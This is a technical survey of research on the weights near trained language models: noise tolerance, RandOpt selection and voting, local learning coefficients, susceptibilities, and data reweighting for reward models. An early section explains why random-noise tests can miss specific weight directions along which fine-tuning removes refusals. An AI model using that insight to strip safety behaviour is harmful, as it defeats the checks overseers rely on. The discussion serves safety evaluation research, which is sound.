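Ordinary training changes many more weights than that, although rounding hides most of the changes. An update smaller than 1/512 of a weight disappears when the result is rounded, according to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026). Trainers usually avoid this loss by keeping a more precise copy of the weights, in which small updates accumulate. In *AuroraRL* (2026), one training step on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model changed the rounded values of only 1.27% of the weights that received an update. If most weights received one, about 100 million rounded values still changed.

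### Why random tests miss chosen directions

Suppose a model loses a safety behaviour whenever its weights move more than 0.01 in one particular direction. Noise of σ = 0.003 moves them that far in that direction only about once in 2,300 draws. Even with 100 such mutually perpendicular directions, about 96% of noisy copies would keep the behaviour. A tester would see a broad safety basin in which noise of length 260 does almost no harm. Yet anyone who knew one of the 100 directions could remove the behaviour by moving the weights just over 0.01 along it.

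Sampling more directions doesn't solve the problem. In a space of 7.6 billion dimensions, the chance that a random direction comes within even 89.4 degrees of a given harmful one is roughly 1 in 10 to the power of 165,000. Peng and colleagues had the same difficulty when plotting the path of a fine-tuning run. Because random directions fail to capture such a path, they used the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones.

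A model's survival under random noise limits how many directions can lead to a nearby edge of the basin. With 10,000 harmful directions instead of 100, only about 1% of noisy copies would keep the behaviour. Survival is therefore useful evidence about changes that resemble random noise. Rounding errors are probably close to random, and their length of about 3 is tiny compared with the noise Qwen2.5-7B survives. The measured basin is therefore a good reason to expect rounding to be harmless, even though the theorem can't guarantee it.

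Fine-tuning differs from random noise because the training data determine the direction of the weight change. Chen and colleagues conjecture that well-meant fine-tuning should do less damage than random noise of the same length, since its purpose is to improve the model. But each training step follows the direction that reduces the loss on the new data fastest, which doesn't protect behaviour the new data don't test. If that direction also weakens refusals, fine-tuning can remove them even when thousands of copies perturbed by random noise of the same length would all still refuse.

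## Do nearby weights hold one behaviour or many?

The average score of noisy copies can stay flat even when some copies improve and others get worse. In March 2026 Gan and Isola searched for copies that improve and found many around large language models, which supports their view that pretraining produces a distribution over weight vectors. They describe many nearby vectors as "experts", better than the stored one at some tasks and worse at others, and call a neighbourhood full of experts a thicket.

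A thicket would fit poorly with the view that a trained model is a region. The usual reason for treating nearby weight vectors as one model is that they behave alike, but nearby weight vectors in a thicket behave differently.

### Counting better neighbours

Gan and Isola define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ],

where s is the score on a task, ε is normal noise of size σ, as before, and m is a margin. So δ(0) is the share of noisy copies that do at least as well as the original.

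The measurements used Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and noise of σ = 0.001. Of 500 noisy copies of the smallest model, none matched the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 8% matched it on Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For the largest model, the shares were 64% on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown.

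Much of the rise from 0% to 64% could mean only that large models tolerate noise. The models picked each token at random according to its probability, so even two runs of one model would get slightly different scores. If the noise had no effect, a copy would match or beat the original about half of the time, or slightly more with ties. Gan and Isola also found that the density of copies that beat the original by a margin of five points rises with model size, which is harder to explain by luck.

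Their second measure, spectral discordance, tests whether the same copies do well on every task. They rank the copies on each of M tasks and compute the correlation C_jk between the ranks on tasks j and k. The discordance is one minus the average correlation:

D = 1 − [1/(M(M − 1))] Σ C_jk, summed over all j ≠ k.

D is 0 if the same copies rank highest on every task, and 1 if a copy's rank on one task is unrelated to its rank on another. Across seven tasks in mathematics, coding, story ordering and chemistry, D rose with model size, and Gan and Isola concluded that the good copies are specialists.

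However, a real trade-off, in which copies that gain on one task tend to lose on others, would push D above 1, to as much as 1.17 with seven tasks. Luck in the scores also pushes D towards 1. Suppose the true correlation between two tasks is 0.6, but luck accounts for half the variance in each task's scores. The measured correlation is then 0.3, and D is 0.7 instead of 0.4. Noise of a fixed σ changes large models less, so luck may account for more of the differences between their copies. Scoring every copy twice, on separate questions, would show how much of its rank is repeatable.

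There is still good reason to expect specialists nearby, because pretraining minimises a loss averaged over many kinds of text, and the weights with the lowest average loss need not be the best for any one kind. For example, if a model has one weight w and two tasks with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², the total loss is lowest at w = 0, where each task has a loss of 1. Moving to w = 0.1 cuts the first loss to 0.81 and raises the second to 1.21, but the total only rises from 2 to 2.02. The total loss is nearly flat around w = 0 even though each task's loss has a steep slope.

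Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that continues a curve from its previous values. They trained it on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, made 1,000 copies with noise of σ = 0.002 added to the weights, and gave them the start of a straight line. The original network did not reliably continue the line, while the copies continued it in many different ways, some of them correct. A network trained only on lines was already almost perfect, so noise could not improve it. Around an untrained network, small noise barely changed the output and produced no good copies.

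### Sample, select and vote

If good copies are common, random guessing should find them. Gan and Isola's procedure, RandOpt, uses no gradient steps. It draws 5,000 noisy copies with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, scores each on 200 training examples and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer.

The results are strong, but they come mostly from the vote. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, list the scores of the best single copy next to those of the vote. These are their figures for Countdown, in percent:

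| Chat model | Original | Best single copy | Vote of 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.7 | 9.1 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 10.4 | 58.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64.8 | 74.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 10.7 | 63.6 |

The best copy of the Llama model is no better than the original, yet the vote is right six times as often. If the other 49 copies were about as accurate as the best one, then on the questions the vote got right, at most about 17% of the copies were right on average, so it's hard to call them experts at Countdown. The vote still works because the copies that are right give the same answer, while the rest give many different wrong ones.

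Some of the gain also comes from correcting the format of answers. Gan and Isola broke down the vote's 86.7% score on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-3B. Questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format contributed 19.0 points, and questions it had got wrong contributed another 12.3.

RandOpt matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in most settings, but it used 50 answers per question while reinforcement learning used one. Gan and Isola acknowledge this and report that voting helps the rival methods too. They also trained single models on the answers used in the voting. In a follow-up, *Iterative RandOpt* (2026), they repeated the cycle four times and got one OLMo 3 7B model to 92.87% on GSM8K. This is useful, but training on selected answers moves the weights in a chosen direction, so the result is weak evidence about the models that lie in random directions.

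### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then tested whether they could get them by adding noise to fewer weights. On Countdown with OLMo 3 7B, adding noise to a single block of layers recovered much of the improvement. Adding noise to a single component within the first block recovered at least 85% of the improvement.

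Dufour and colleagues then changed the logits instead of the weights. Logits are the scores a language model computes for every token in its vocabulary before choosing one. They gave each member of the ensemble one random number per token and added these numbers to the logits at every step and on every question. For OLMo the numbers had a standard deviation of 2, so a typical member multiplied or divided a token's odds by about seven. This rarely changes the choice when the model is confident, but it can when two tokens have similar scores, and the rest of the answer may then differ. The selection and voting procedures were the same as before.

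| OLMo 3 7B (chat version) | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Averaged weights of selected copies | 68.4 | 62.0 |
| Vote of 50 noisy copies | 91.7 | 80.7 |
| Vote of 50 copies with random output biases | 90.7 | 81.3 |
| Vote of 50 ordinary random answers | 92.1 | 77.7 |

The noisy copies in the table were the best of 5,000 and the biased ones the best of 1,000. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the vote scored 74.7% with only 1,000 noisy copies to choose from, well below the output biases. But in a matched comparison with Gan and Isola's own code, where both methods had 5,000 candidates, the scores were 70.0% and 72.7%, a borderline difference. That comparison covered 28 pairs of model and task. Output biases won three, noisy weights won three, and the other 22 showed no significant difference. It is therefore fairer to call the two methods equally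 good than to call one better.

The last row of the table may be the most damaging to the thicket account. It shows the result for one unmodified model that samples 50 answers to each question, with no selection. Gan and Isola reported 66.8% for this baseline on Countdown, far below RandOpt's 85.0%, but Dufour and colleagues got 92.0% with the same prompts and scoring. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, may explain the gap, since Dufour and colleagues fixed it at 0.7 and found that weaker models are very sensitive to it.

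Selection matters for weaker models. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, voting over ordinary answers scored 24.9%, the noisy copies 33.2% and the output biases 40.4%. Selection sometimes favours unimpressive behaviour. On a chemistry test, two Qwen models rose from 6% or 7% to exactly 31.9% under either method, which is the score a model would get by always naming the most common class.

The team also looked for experts in a large vision model, DINOv3. They added noise to its weights and trained a new classifier on each noisy copy. On satellite images from the hardest region, this raised accuracy by 1.0 point, while adding random biases to the class scores raised it by 6.2 points. A simple formula that corrected the class frequencies raised it by 3.7 points, so miscalibrated outputs explain much of the 6.2-point gain.

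### What the first-order argument shows

Dufour and colleagues explain why such different changes have similar effects with a linear approximation. Let ℓ(x; θ) be the logits for input x, and J(x) the table of slopes that gives how fast each logit changes with each weight. For a small change ε,

ℓ(x; θ + ε) ≈ ℓ(x; θ) + J(x)ε.

To leading order, noise anywhere in the network just shifts the logits. They checked this by finding the positions in a text where noise changed the model's preferred token and counting how often the approximation predicted the same new token. It matched 97.5% of the time at σ = 0.00025, 89.7% at 0.001, 75.9% at 0.002 and 47.2% at 0.004. The approximation is good at the scale of most of their experiments, but RandOpt also uses copies at 0.003, where the approximation is much less accurate.

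This argument alone can't rule out experts, because the shift J(x)ε depends on the input. The earlier two-weight model is exactly linear in its weights, so moving from the shape-only solution to the background-only one is a pure output shift. That move changes nothing on the training inputs but reverses the answer when shape and background conflict. A fixed bias can't do this, because it adds the same amount to every output. The case against the thicket account therefore rests on the experiments, where fixed biases did as well as noisy weights.

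Averaging the weights of the 50 selected copies tests whether they share a useful change. It shrinks independent noise about sevenfold but keeps anything the copies have in common. If they had nothing in common, the average would lie close to the original and should behave much like it. The average gained only 1.8 points on Countdown, which suggests that the copies share little that is useful, though each could still be good in a different way.

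The reply shows that large gains from selecting and voting over noisy copies do not establish that the copies are experts, and that the gains do not require noise throughout the network. It leaves open whether the density of better copies keeps rising with model size, since the language experiments stop at 7 billion weights. Dufour and colleagues also say that their findings do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights.

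### Looking for one good neighbour

A single copy that does better on new questions would be more direct evidence, because there is no vote to explain the gain. On Countdown with OLMo, the best copy Dufour and colleagues found gained 11 points on the 200 questions used for selection but 2.4 on others. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, saw the same pattern when they picked the best of 1,000 noisy copies:

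| Task and model | Gain on selection questions | Gain on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 13.7 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3 | −1.2 |

Most of the apparent expertise is luck, as expected when picking the top score out of a thousand, but some of it is real on two of the three tasks. Cendra and colleagues also ran a search that used earlier scores to choose the next candidate. One run found a neighbour of Qwen2.5-3B that scored 34.5% on Countdown's test questions, against 15.5% for the original. They couldn't find that region again, even when they searched the same 64-dimensional slice of weight space.

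The best evidence for useful structure comes from Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, who combined 500 noisy copies into one update. They gave more weight to copies that scored well and pointed in compatible directions, kept the update only if it helped on separate examples, and then searched again around the improved model. Across 25 model-task pairs, the original averaged 41.9, the best single copy 43.5, the combined model 50.0 and the vote 56.3. The combined model answers each question once, so voting can't explain its 8.1-point gain over the original. Fitting an output bias might achieve some of the same gain, so it would be a useful control.

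They also split the 50 best copies into random halves and compared the halves. The two halves shared a set of preferred directions in all 25 cases but a common average direction in only 10, which is compatible with the poor results of plain averaging. Dufour and colleagues found no clustering when they measured the angles between selected copies, but that test is too weak to settle the matter. If every selected copy moved 3.7σ in one shared useful direction, about the largest move expected in 5,000 draws, the cosine between two copies of a 7-billion-weight model would rise by only about 0.000000002.

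Yoshihara and Hamade (2026), in *Modular Norm RandOpt*, add evidence for voting. They adjusted the size of the noise to each part of the network. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a vote of 25 copies perturbed this way beat a vote of RandOpt's best 25 out of 300, even though those 25 were the only ones drawn, with no selection. Most of the gain came from a better spread of correct votes across questions, rather than from more high-scoring copies.

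### Peak, floor or thicket?

The literature now contains three accounts of the weights near a trained model. In the first, they perform worse than the model. In the second, they perform about as well. In the third, there are better-performing weights all around it.

| Picture | Models | Noise | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (Peng and colleagues) | 7 to 8 billion weights | Up to half of each layer's length | Probability given to answers |
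| Peak (Gan and Isola) | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | σ = 0.001 | Right or wrong, each copy separately |
| Flat floor (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Flat up to σ of 0.001 to 0.0015 | Right or wrong |
| Better points nearby (Gan and Isola) | Qwen2.5, up to 32 billion | σ = 0.001 | Right or wrong, each copy separately |

Scoring explains part of the disagreement, as discussed earlier. A simple approximation explains much of the rest. For noise of size σ, the change in a task's expected score is roughly

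σGz − ½σ²T,

where G is the steepness of the score's slope at the trained weights, z is a standard normal number that varies from copy to copy, and T is the total downward curvature over all directions. The slope helps half of the copies and hurts the other half. The curvature costs every copy about the same. The share of copies that improve is Φ(−σT/2G), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. The following numbers are invented to show the effect:

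| Case | Typical effect of slope | Cost of curvature | Copies that improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, σ = 0.001 | 2 points | 8 points | 0.003% |
| Small model, σ = 0.0001 | 0.2 points | 0.08 points | 34% |
| Large model, σ = 0.001 | 2 points | 0.5 points | 40% |

An isolated peak, a flat floor and a region containing better models can all be accurate descriptions of the same kind of surface. The small model looks like an isolated peak at the larger noise scale. At a tenth of that scale, a third of its neighbours are better, but by too little for most tests to detect. The large model's noisy copies score only half a point lower on average, which would make the surface look flat, but the best of 1,000 copies would gain about six points.

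Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, prove the slope part of this account. A random step's component along any fixed direction is about σ, so the slope's effect on a random copy has standard deviation σG regardless of how many weights the model has. The expected gain of the best of N copies grows roughly as σG√(2 ln N). They found that the score of Qwen2.5-0.5B is roughly linear at noise scales around 0.0001, a tenth of the scale at which Gan and Isola saw a peak. They also prove that, in this linear range, selecting copies for one task does not on average move them along an unrelated direction. If refusal depended only on such a direction, selecting for mathematics would affect it no more than unselected noise does.

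The approximation with ordinary downward curvature can't produce Gan and Isola's 64%, because at most half of the copies would improve. Ties may account for the difference, or the original may sit in a shallow dip. Dufour and colleagues found some evidence of a dip in OLMo. When they added noise to any one of several weight tables in its first block, 92% to 98% of the copies beat the original on the 200 selection questions for Countdown. It is more likely that the original has a weakness that almost any random change reduces, because changes that almost always help can hardly be finding rare expertise. Part of the effect may be the original's bad luck on those 200 questions. On 200 held-out questions, copies with noise in all their weights averaged 69.4% against the original's 67.7%, a difference of about three questions.

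The voting results show that copies within the region can have the same average skill but answer many questions differently. OLMo's selected copies were each right on about 70% of Countdown questions, while their vote was right on about 92%. That is possible only if the copies disagree on at least a fifth of the questions. Even the exact stored weights don't determine those answers unless the model always takes its most likely token, since 50 random answers from the unmodified model disagree enough for a vote to reach 92% too.

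## What does sampling around a trained model measure?

Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so many of the noisy copies in the earlier experiments fit the training data worse than the original. Researchers who work with singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, instead sample weight vectors that are close to the trained one and fit its training data nearly as well. They then measure how the loss varies across the sample.

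### Building the local posterior

Let w* be the trained weights and L(w) the average loss of weights w on n training examples. The local posterior gives each weight vector a probability proportional to

exp{−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²}.

With β = 1 and γ = 0, this is Bayes' rule with a prior that treats all weight vectors as equally likely. With 1,000 examples, a rise of 0.01 in the average loss then makes a vector e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely. Lowering β, called the inverse temperature, softens this penalty. If nβ is 30, the same rise makes the vector only 1.35 times less likely, so the samples can spread out.

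The second term pulls the samples towards w*. Without it they could drift away to unrelated solutions. If nβ were zero, only the pull would remain, and the samples would be w* plus Gaussian noise with σ = 1/√γ. The loss term narrows that cloud in the directions where the loss rises steeply. In a direction with curvature h, the standard deviation becomes

1/√(nβh + γ).

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses nβ = 30 and γ = 300 in its experiments on a small language model. With these settings, the samples have a standard deviation of 0.058 in a flat direction and 0.006 in a direction with a curvature of 1,000.

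### Drawing the samples

Nobody can calculate this distribution directly for a large network, so researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at w* and repeats the update

new w = w − (η/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η ξ,

where η is the step size, ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss, estimated on a small batch of data, and ξ is fresh standard normal noise for every weight. Without the noise this would be gradient descent with a pull towards w*. The noise keeps pushing the weights away while the other terms bring them back. If the steps are small and the run is long enough, the weights should visit each place about as often as the local posterior prescribes. The researcher then averages the quantity of interest over the visited weights.

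The step size η is hard to choose. Before the noise is added, each step multiplies the distance from w* along a direction with curvature h by 1 − ηk/2, where k = nβh + γ. If ηk is above 4, every step overshoots by more than the last and the run diverges. At ηk = 2 the run is stable, but the samples have twice the correct variance along that direction. In a network, k varies enormously between directions, so a step small enough for the steepest direction may barely explore the flattest.

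### The local learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by at most ε. For small ε, apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases,

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). For one weight with loss w², the loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The volume is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = ½. With loss w⁴ the volume is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. If the permitted loss becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first interval shrinks a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. The flatter solution has the smaller coefficient.

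For a bowl-shaped minimum with d weights, λ is d/2. In the classical formula, V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(det H), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At the bottom of w⁴ the second derivative is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The same happens in neural networks, because their continuous symmetries create directions in which the loss does not change. Singular learning theory covers these cases, where λ is below d/2.

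Under this theory, a Bayesian can also compare two solutions, because the probability of the region around a solution is roughly proportional to e^(−nL(w*)) n^(−λ). If a w²-type and a w⁴-type solution have equal loss, then with 10,000 examples the flatter w⁴-type solution gets about 10,000^(1/4) = 10 times the probability, up to a constant. But a loss advantage of 0.001 would multiply the probability by 22,000 on the same data, so the LLC matters mainly between solutions that fit almost equally well.

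Measuring V(ε) directly is out of the question in millions of dimensions. The usual estimator is

λ̂ = nβ[average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*)].

If we ignore the pull, the average of w² over its local posterior is 1/(2nβ), and the average of w⁴ over its own is 1/(4nβ). Multiplying these by nβ gives the correct values, ½ and ¼.

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility is about a change in the data. Choose some measurable property φ(w), such as the loss on a particular kind of text, and replace a small fraction u of the training data with new data. The local posterior shifts, and so does the average of φ. Divided by nβ, the rate of this shift at u = 0 is the susceptibility χ, and Baker and colleagues prove that

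χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where Cov is the covariance over the local posterior and ΔL(w) is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Changing the data multiplies the probability of each sample by a factor proportional to exp(−nβuΔL). Samples that do relatively well on the new data gain weight, and the average of φ rises if those samples tend to have high φ. One set of samples can therefore predict the effect of many changes to the data without any retraining.

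For example, suppose the new data for the two-weight model of shape and background are the conflicting input (1, −1) with the correct answer 1. Let φ be the squared loss on that input, and set γ to 100. Then χ is −0.0008 around the shape-only solution (1, 0) and −0.32 around the background-only solution (0, 1). Adding conflicting examples should therefore quickly improve the background-only model and hardly change the shape-only model, which already answers them correctly.

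The LLC is ½ at every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, including both solutions. Two models with the same LLC may therefore behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

### Structure in small language models

Baker and colleagues used a transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads in two layers. For each head, they defined φ as the rise in loss when only that head's weights varied. They estimated how φ would change if individual tokens counted more, using 20,000 tokens from each text collection, and looked for the main patterns in the resulting table of tokens and heads.

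The largest pattern was nearly the same in every head and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next largest accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it picked out the induction circuit, a group of five heads that continues repeated sequences. For example, if a rare surname has followed "Marguerite" once, the circuit raises that surname's probability the next time "Marguerite" appears. The same split appeared in models trained from four seeds. Earlier work on the same model had identified the heads in this circuit, so the match is a good check of the method. Without that work, a pattern with less than 2% of the variance would have been easy to overlook.

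In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M and 780,000 tokens in context. A clustering algorithm found 510 groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities. Asterisks used for multiplication and for formatting fell into different groups, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject shared a group. Tokens in the same group also had similar susceptibilities in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion weights. However, clustering the tokens afresh using the larger models' susceptibilities gave only 241 to 358 groups. One would expect a more capable model to distinguish more patterns, so the drop may reflect the difficulty of sampling in more dimensions, which Gordon and colleagues list as one possible cause.

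### Choosing data to shape a model

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data affects a model, one can also work backwards from a desired effect to a change in the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give this procedure its name. Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ with one row per property and one column per training example. A small change dh in the weights of the examples changes the properties by dμ = χ dh, up to a constant. The smallest reweighting that achieves a target dμ is then

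dh = χ⁺dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square.

In their first test, they retrained the 3-million-weight transformer after changing how much weight training gave to the tokens most associated with the induction circuit. Giving those tokens zero weight almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Multiplying their weight by four made it form sooner, often with three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This is a fairly easy test, since anyone might guess that a model trained without repeated sequences won't learn to continue them.

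In the second test, small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as correct or incorrect, from data that two rules fit equally well. The Nested rule accepts only properly nested strings, while the Equal-Count rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The training data left out the strings on which the rules disagree, such as "))((", so a model's answers on those strings show which rule it has learned.

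Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities around 30 trained models and looked for training examples that should raise the LLC of one solution more than the other's. They generated more examples of two such types and trained 100 new models on each dataset:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the left-out strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

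High accuracy indicates a Nested solution. Both shifts went in the predicted direction, even though the Nested and Equal-Count rules classify all the added strings identically, but only one shift happened for the predicted reason. The "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of the Nested solutions and hardly affected the others, as predicted. The "almost equal" strings were expected to raise the LLC of the Equal-Count solutions, but they lowered the LLC of all solutions, most of all the Nested ones. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a linear approximation.

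### The reward-model study

In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried the method on a reward model, a case closer to practical use, in *Patterning in Practice*. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train chat models. Many reward models favour long or heavily formatted answers regardless of quality. The team trained one from Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and tested it on RM-Bench. The correct answer has the richer style in the benchmark's Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the Hard split.

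The properties φ were the losses on the three splits. The target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard, and the pseudoinverse converted this target into one weight per training pair. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained new reward models on the reweighted data, and reused the weights for three other models without computing new susceptibilities. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

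| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B (weights from 9B) | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B (weights from 9B) | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (weights from 9B) | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

Accuracy on the Normal split fell slightly, so the new models rely less on style but don't judge content any better. The effect varied by subject. On chat questions, the 9B model's accuracy went from 90.5% on Easy and 29.9% on Hard to about 66% on both, which almost removes the bias, but on coding questions nothing changed.

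As a serious side effect, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on prompts that a model should answer instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs low weights. Restoring the weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain on Hard. A finer target, with separate losses for each subject, nearly avoided the problem (a drop of 1.7 points), but it gained only 10.2 points on Hard and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3.

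RM-Bench was used both to define the target and as the main test, and the team consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so no benchmark was fully held out. The intervention was also far too large for the linear approximation to guarantee anything. The sampling took about 2,000 GPU-hours. A rival method, tested on a different reward model, suppresses formatting features inside the model without retraining and gained up to 13.2 points on Hard.

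### Is the neighbourhood the thing being measured?

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) takes a very literal form of the region view. It calls the neighbourhood of a checkpoint its "local Bayesian model" and studies the network through it. The best argument for this view is that the LLC and susceptibilities depend on how the loss changes when the weights move, so a complete record of the stored model's outputs would not determine them. Baker and colleagues found that a token's susceptibility had very little correlation with the model's loss on that token, so sampling provides information that an ordinary test of the loss does not.

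Information from nearby weights can also help predict training. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million weights on grids of filled and empty cells. Every grid had a connected path of filled cells from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would make this rule easier to learn. When the team retrained the model with more sparse grids, it learned the rule faster.

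However, a single weight vector provides more than outputs. One can also calculate the slopes and curvatures of the loss at that exact point. If the samples stay close to w*, the covariance is roughly

Cov(φ, ΔL) ≈ Σ (slope of φ) × (slope of ΔL) × (variance of the samples),

summed over perpendicular directions in which the samples vary independently. For the background-only solution this gives 0.32, against an exact value of 0.3208, without drawing any samples. Baker and colleagues' φ has no slope at a minimum, so there one would need curvatures, and for a loss like w⁴ even those are zero. Sampling is then a practical way to get at higher derivatives. Still, in many cases the exact stored weights already contain most of the information that people attribute to the region.

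The clusters in Pythia-14M support this. Gordon and colleagues compared them with features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal signals into simpler parts, and it needs only one checkpoint. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a matching feature. So about half of the structure found by sampling a neighbourhood can also be found from the signals of a single weight vector, even though the features came from a different model.

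In the reward-model results, the weights computed around the 9B checkpoint worked about equally well for the 2B and 27B models, even though the three models' weight vectors have different dimensions. So the weights must capture something about the training pairs, or about how Gemma models learn from them, that isn't specific to the region around one checkpoint. Their weak transfer to Llama suggests that this isn't a property of the data alone.

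### The pull sets the size of the region

The true LLC depends only on the limit of very small ε. An estimate also depends on γ, because the pull keeps the samples from spreading as far as the loss would allow. For the one-weight losses, with nβ = 30, the estimator gives:

| Strength of the pull | Loss w² (true value 0.50) | Loss w⁴ (true value 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| γ = 1 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
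| γ = 300 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

With the settings Baker and colleagues used, the pull outweighs the loss in every direction with a curvature below 10. The two solutions stay in the same order, so comparisons under one fixed setting can still be informative, but the values depend as much on γ as on the network. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) found a log-linear relation between γ and the estimated LLC of one trained model. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) varies γ from 1 to 5 and the step size by a factor of 300 between experiments to keep the sampler numerically stable, so it would be risky to compare LLCs across those experiments.

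The pull also makes the estimate depend on how the weights express a function, because it relies on distances between weights. Relabelling or rescaling changes these distances but not the true LLC. For example, in the network y = abx, with correct output x, the weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, and both have a true LLC of ½. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the estimates are about 0.14 and 0.48, because the loss is about fifty times more steeply curved at the second point.

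*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) restricts the usual interpretation of the estimator to the neighbourhood of a local minimum, but many checkpoints aren't at a minimum, especially in the middle of training. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that on a slope of constant steepness g, the estimate is −(nβ)²g²/γ. For g = 1 and the settings above, that is −3, a meaningless value for an exponent that describes a shrinking volume. An alternative estimator based on the variance of the loss gives +3, which looks reasonable but reflects only the slope and the pull.

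Small batches of data add a further error to the variance-based estimator, since the measured loss varies from batch to batch even when the weights don't change. Cai measured this in small networks trained on handwritten digits. At one checkpoint, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the apparent variance. After Cai subtracted it, the estimate fell and then rose during training in all five runs, whereas the uncorrected estimate kept falling over the later period.

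### Can the samplers be trusted?

The exact LLC of a real language model is unknown, so a sampler's estimate can't be checked against it. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) instead tests five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. These networks multiply their input by several weight tables in a row with no other function in between, and mathematicians have worked out their exact LLCs.

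Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. For plain SGLD, though, a significant share of runs diverged at the very step sizes where the rest were accurate. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight were accurate over a wider range and more often ranked networks in the right order. Errors also depended on the type of solution. SGLD consistently gave too low an LLC at the flattest solutions and was accurate at more typical ones, while the adaptive variants gave values that were too high at the typical ones. (The tests on typical solutions used networks of only about 10,000 weights, because the exact answer is expensive to compute.)

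This matters for interpreting the language-model results because Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD, while Gordon and colleagues used an adaptive version. When Hitchcock and Hoogland tried both kinds on a four-layer transformer, the adaptive sampler failed conspicuously if the step was too large. Plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values with no obvious warning. Researchers usually choose settings by plotting the loss during sampling and rejecting settings that produce spikes or drift. Hitchcock and colleagues did this in their 2026 work, but they call the robustness of the practice an open question. A smooth loss trace is necessary but not sufficient, because a sampler can produce one while staying in too small a part of the region.

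The standard proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient does not grow too fast far from the solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption, so the proofs don't cover them. They regard the success of local sampling as an unexplained empirical fact. Wang and colleagues cite the same problem as a limitation of their reward-model study.

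### Training does not draw from the posterior

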